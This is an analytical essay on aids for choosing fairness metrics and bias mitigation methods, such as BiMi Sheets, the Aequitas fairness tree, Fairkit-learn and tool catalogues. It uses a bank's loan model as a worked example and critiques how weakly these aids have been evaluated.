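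Correlations, like those in the toolkit survey, don't show what causes adoption. If companies with more support use more toolkits, the support may have led to the use, or companies that already cared about fairness may have both provided more support and used more toolkits.

An experiment could test whether the difficulty of choosing an intervention or a lack of time holds teams back more. Researchers could recruit teams that already have a duty to act, data on groups and permission to use that data, then randomly assign each team to receive a metric and method chosen by an expert for its model, two extra weeks, both, or neither. Six months later, they would check which teams had a working intervention. If the expert's choice helped as much without the extra time as with it, the difficulty of choosing was probably holding those teams back. If only the extra weeks helped, the problem was time.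 If teams needed both, it would make little sense to call either barrier the main one. Repeating the experiment with teams that have no duty to act would show whether help with choosing makes any difference to them.

Changes in the law offer a cheaper but less reliable test. The US credit rule changed while the available toolkits stayed much the same. If lenders now cut back on testing, that would suggest the legal duty had sustained it. Researchers would need lenders to share their records, though, because regulators keep fair lending inspections confidential.

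## Do guides, catalogues and comparison tools make the choice easier?

Some of these aids probably save time, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. The strongest evidence concerns Fairkit-learn, software that helped students find models that were both fair and accurate. However, the researchers in that study had already picked the fairness metrics. The aids matter most to teams that have a duty to act and usable data on groups.

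### Information sheets for methods

BiMi Sheets are standard descriptions of bias mitigation methods. Defrance and colleagues proposed them after checking the online documentation of 20 methods and finding many gaps. For 11 of the 13 methods from AI Fairness 360, they couldn't find a clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute the method handles, such as whether it works with more than two groups.

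Each sheet has six sections. All except the first use labels to make methods easy to compare and free text to give the details. This is a condensed version of the sheet for calibrated equalized odds.

| Section | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata | Version 0.6.1, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Method description | For yes-or-no decisions and any type of data; replaces some people's predicted probabilities with the average rate for their group |
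| Pipeline architecture | Post-processing; needs a model with calibrated scores |
| Fairness type | One attribute with two groups; aims to equalise one type of error while keeping scores calibrated; no guarantee |
| Implementation constraints | Python and scikit-learn; data must be in AI Fairness 360's own format |
| Tested use cases | Did not seem to improve fairness on the US census income data |

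Staff at a bank could read this in two minutes, and the last row might save them days of work. That row is also consistent with the large comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in which one version of the method usually made both fairness and performance worse.

The sheet would be less useful to the lender that can't use applicants' groups when it makes a decision, because no label shows whether a method needs that information. A careful reader could work it out from the words "the average rate for their group", but someone who filtered by label would keep a method they can't use.

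Some sheets also contain mistakes. The grid search sheet includes a description of a different method that produces a randomised model, so a bank that had ruled out random decisions might reject grid search by mistake. The sheet for disparate impact remover describes the method as changing the labels, but it actually changes the other data about each person. These errors are easy to correct, but a newcomer would be unlikely to notice them.

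Defrance and colleagues started with 24 sheets, which cover a small share of the methods in at least 341 research papers. Twenty of the sheets are for methods in AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn. The sheets are on a separate website, which practitioners have to find before they can use them to choose a method. Defrance and colleagues suggest that the toolkits adopt the sheets, which would put them where practitioners already look. They don't report testing the sheets with practitioners.

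### Decision trees for metrics

A decision tree asks a series of questions and ends at a fairness metric. The Aequitas toolkit comes with a well-known one called the fairness tree. Ruf and Detyniecki proposed another, the Fairness Compass, in *Towards the right kind of fairness in AI* (2021). (It is easy to confuse with *FairCompass* (2023), a separate work that cites it.)

In simplified form, the first question in the Aequitas tree is whether the bank cares more about who gets loans or about whom the model's mistakes affect. If the bank cares more about mistakes, the next question is whether the decision helps people or punishes them. The tree leads to metrics about people who wrongly miss out if the decision helps, and about people the model wrongly selects if it punishes. The bank then has to choose which people to compare, such as everyone in each group or only those it refused.

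The bank could take its adjusted loan model, which approves 60 people in A and 50 in B, down several branches.

| The bank's answers | What it compares | A | B | Worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals should match group sizes | Share of applicants approved | 60/100 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 | B |
| Loans help; compare people who would repay | Share of them refused | 14/70 = 0.20 | 10/50 = 0.20 | Neither |
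| Loans help; compare people the bank refused | Share of them who would repay | 14/40 = 0.35 | 10/50 = 0.20 | A |
| Loans help; compare everyone | Share wrongly refused | 14/100 = 0.14 | 10/100 = 0.10 | A |
| Loans can harm; compare people who would default | Share of them approved | 4/30 = 0.13 | 10/50 = 0.20 | B |

The tree reduces dozens of metrics to a handful, and the bank can use it without knowing any formulas. But depending on the bank's answers, the same model can still look biased against B, biased against A, or fair.

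The question about help and punishment is also harder than it looks. A loan helps someone who can repay it but may leave someone who can't with debts and a damaged credit record. A bank and a debt charity might well disagree about which branch of the tree to take. A data scientist who picks "help" because it seems obvious is making a contested value judgement in what looks like a technical step.

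One argument for the tree is that the bank has to make this judgement anyway, and a data scientist might otherwise make it by copying a line of sample code. The tree lets the bank write down its answers in plain words, so a lawyer or customer can challenge them. The bank should write them down before it calculates any results.

### Software that compares models

Once the bank has chosen a metric, it still has many models to compare. *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who’s the fairest of them all?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) presents Fairkit-learn, free software that trains many models and shows the user the best trade-offs. It combines scikit-learn's models with the metrics and methods in AI Fairness 360.

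The user provides a dataset, types of model, ranges of settings, metrics and a protected attribute, as Johnson and Brun explain in *Fairkit-learn* (2022). The user can also add pre-processing and post-processing methods. The software then tries the combinations and drops every model that another one beats. Suppose the bank gets these four:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
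| 1 | 81% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.02 |

The software would drop model 3, because model 2 is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The other three form the Pareto-optimal set, meaning that moving from one to another always improves one measure and worsens the other. The bank has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap.

In a demonstration on data about reoffending, Fairkit-learn narrowed about 80 models to seven. Johnson and colleagues point out that accepting an accuracy of 63% instead of 68% raised the fairness score from 65% to 69%. They call this a large gain in fairness for a small loss in quality. But accuracy fell by five points and fairness rose by four, so another team could reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

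Johnson and colleagues tested the software with 54 students on an advanced software engineering course, who did the study as homework. Each student used scikit-learn, AI Fairness 360 and Fairkit-learn, and the researchers varied the order of the tools. Students worked with a different dataset for each tool, and the three datasets covered reoffending, German credit and US census income. With each tool, students looked for the most accurate model, the fairest model and the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

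Students generally found fairer models with AI Fairness 360 than with Fairkit-learn when fairness was the only goal. But when they had to balance fairness and accuracy, they chose fairer models with Fairkit-learn and lost almost no accuracy. On the census data, these models were both fairer and more accurate than those they found with the other tools.

The paper also reports that Fairkit-learn can lead users to models that are up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they would probably train with scikit-learn. This is a weak comparison because scikit-learn has no fairness metrics, and many students who used it had so little idea how to judge fairness that almost any fairness metric would have helped them. Twenty-one relied on accuracy or a related measure. Eight of these chose a model because it had the highest accuracy, while three thought lower accuracy was a sign of fairness.

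The comparison with AI Fairness 360 is more useful, but it doesn't show which part of Fairkit-learn helped. Fairkit-learn searched through models automatically, while students using the other tools had to program any search themselves. The benefit may have come from trying more models, and a chart of the trade-offs may have added little.

The students also had an easier choice than a bank would. The researchers had selected a few metrics and decided which groups counted as privileged, so the study is weak evidence about choosing among more than 70 metrics. Only one student had worked as a data scientist. Even when they could see the trade-offs, students sometimes failed to choose the fairest model.

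Fairkit-learn isn't easy to assess from its documentation either. Mim and colleagues had to read a research paper about the toolkit to learn which types of algorithm it supports, even though one of them had helped to create it.

### Automated selection

Some software automates more of the search. *Aequitas Flow*, a 2024 extension of the Aequitas toolkit, runs whole experiments with pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods. It loads and splits the data, uses an optimiser to select the settings to try, and calculates fairness and performance metrics. Researchers can use these metrics to compare methods, and practitioners can use them to select a model.

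This could save the bank much of the work of running 1,350 tests, but the bank still has to specify which methods to include and define a good result. If the bank asks only for a small gap in approval rates, the search might return a method that widens the equal opportunity gap, as adversarial debiasing did on the census data.

Automation can also leave people with a poorer understanding of their own choice. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) describes a study that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The researchers who ran that study thought automation made users more efficient but might reduce their understanding, because users explored less. This could become a problem for the bank when a regulator asks why it chose reweighing and it can only say that the software ranked that method first.

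Other software offers advice while people work. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* describes Retrograde, which monitors the code a data scientist writes in an online notebook. When they import data or train a model, Retrograde may warn them about a possible fairness problem, such as data that include race or gender. This could help people who wouldn't know what to search for, although someone has to install the software first.

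### Catalogues of tools

A catalogue can shorten a search, but it may contain little information about quality. The public list of 62 projects by Mim and colleagues helps a bank rule projects out on practical grounds, but it doesn't show how well each project reduces bias. Information about project activity also goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking it.

Official catalogues can have more serious problems. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, examined AI governance tools that governments and international organisations had published or promoted, including guidance, questionnaires and software. They found that more than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised.

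The three are the four-fifths rule, when people apply it outside US hiring, and SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Kaye and Dixon say SHAP and LIME can mislead people who use them to explain a complex model as a whole.

The 38% figure shows that official guidance repeats contested measures, but most of the cases concern explanations of models and have little to do with choosing a fairness metric. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that, of the 18 tools the researchers closely examined, six mentioned SHAP, LIME or both. If the percentage refers to the same 18 tools, it means seven, so at most one was counted solely because of the four-fifths rule. A brief mention also counted as much as a recommendation.

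Kaye and Dixon found the four-fifths rule in AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. A bank could therefore use the Aequitas tree to choose a metric carefully, then judge the result by a threshold from US employment law. Official guidance can spread this problem. In its method for assessing fairness, for example, Singapore's monetary authority mentions one of the tools that use the rule.

Kaye and Dixon also found the criticised measures in at least 12 entries in a large catalogue run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Andrews gives the number as 15. Kaye and Dixon argue that anyone who publishes a catalogue acts as a gatekeeper and is responsible for ensuring quality. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns but couldn't vet every tool and didn't endorse any of them. The OECD planned to let people report problems.

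Testing every tool in a large catalogue may well be impossible, but a practitioner in a hurry could easily take a listing on an official website as a recommendation. A catalogue could reduce this risk by stating beside each entry what has been checked and when. The World Privacy Forum has continued to call for a repeatable way to test governance tools, including in later comments on the US government's AI Action Plan.

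### Who gets to choose

All these aids can still leave one data scientist to make the choice alone. Wong and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits they found through research papers and the kind of Google searches a practitioner might try. The toolkits mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they called for other people to take part. They offered little help with involving those people or dealing with power inside a company.

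At the bank, a data scientist might use Fairkit-learn to find a fairer loan model, but a manager could reject the model because it is two points less accurate. A better chart might help the data scientist explain the trade-off, but it wouldn't give them authority over the decision or give the people refused loans any say in it.

Practitioners can help design an aid and adapt it to how their company works. Madaio and other researchers developed a fairness checklist with practitioners. Deng and colleagues describe a later study in which data scientists and product managers changed the items on a fairness checklist and built them into their existing tools and routines. Earlier research had found that such checklists rarely became part of daily work.

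This is evidence that people will use an aid they can adapt, but it doesn't show that their systems became fairer. A team that can edit a checklist could delete an item that would delay a launch. Working with practitioners also doesn't bring in the people their systems affect, who may want different items on the checklist.

### Tests of real decisions

Most tests measure how easy an aid is to use. Berman and colleagues looked at 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 responsible AI tools, ten of them software toolkits. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether a tool causes the change it is meant to cause. Two of these described early trials of workshop guides, and a third asserted that a guide was effective. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field.

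An aid can be easy to use and still lead to bad choices. A decision tree that one person can finish in two minutes might score better in a usability test than one that requires a meeting with lawyers and loan officers, even though the meeting might lead to a better metric. Berman and colleagues similarly argue that many tools are meant to change how people work, but evaluators often rate tools highly for fitting into existing routines.

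The user study in *FairSight* (2019) shows how different a typical test can be from a real decision. It compared FairSight, a visual tool for fair decision-making, with Google's What-If Tool on 12 small tasks. The researchers measured whether people could point to the relevant information and asked them to rate how understandable and useful each tool was, but did not measure whether anyone made a fairer decision at work. Wong and colleagues later left FairSight out of their study because practitioners didn't seem to use it widely.

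Evaluations also tend to study one person at a time. In one study that Berman and colleagues describe, participants played a team's decision-maker and reviewed a notebook supposedly prepared by a colleague. This is more realistic than giving someone a toolkit and a dataset, but participants had no teammates who could disagree with them or refuse to delay the product.

Little seems to have changed since 2024. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues includes only two controlled experiments, although it would have excluded studies of students, like the one on Fairkit-learn.

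Good tests of whether an aid improves decisions are hard to run, partly because the software keeps changing. Fairlearn's developers added charts only after Johnson and colleagues had run their study. A company's working methods may also change during a long trial. A two-year trial may therefore produce a result about a version that nobody uses any more.
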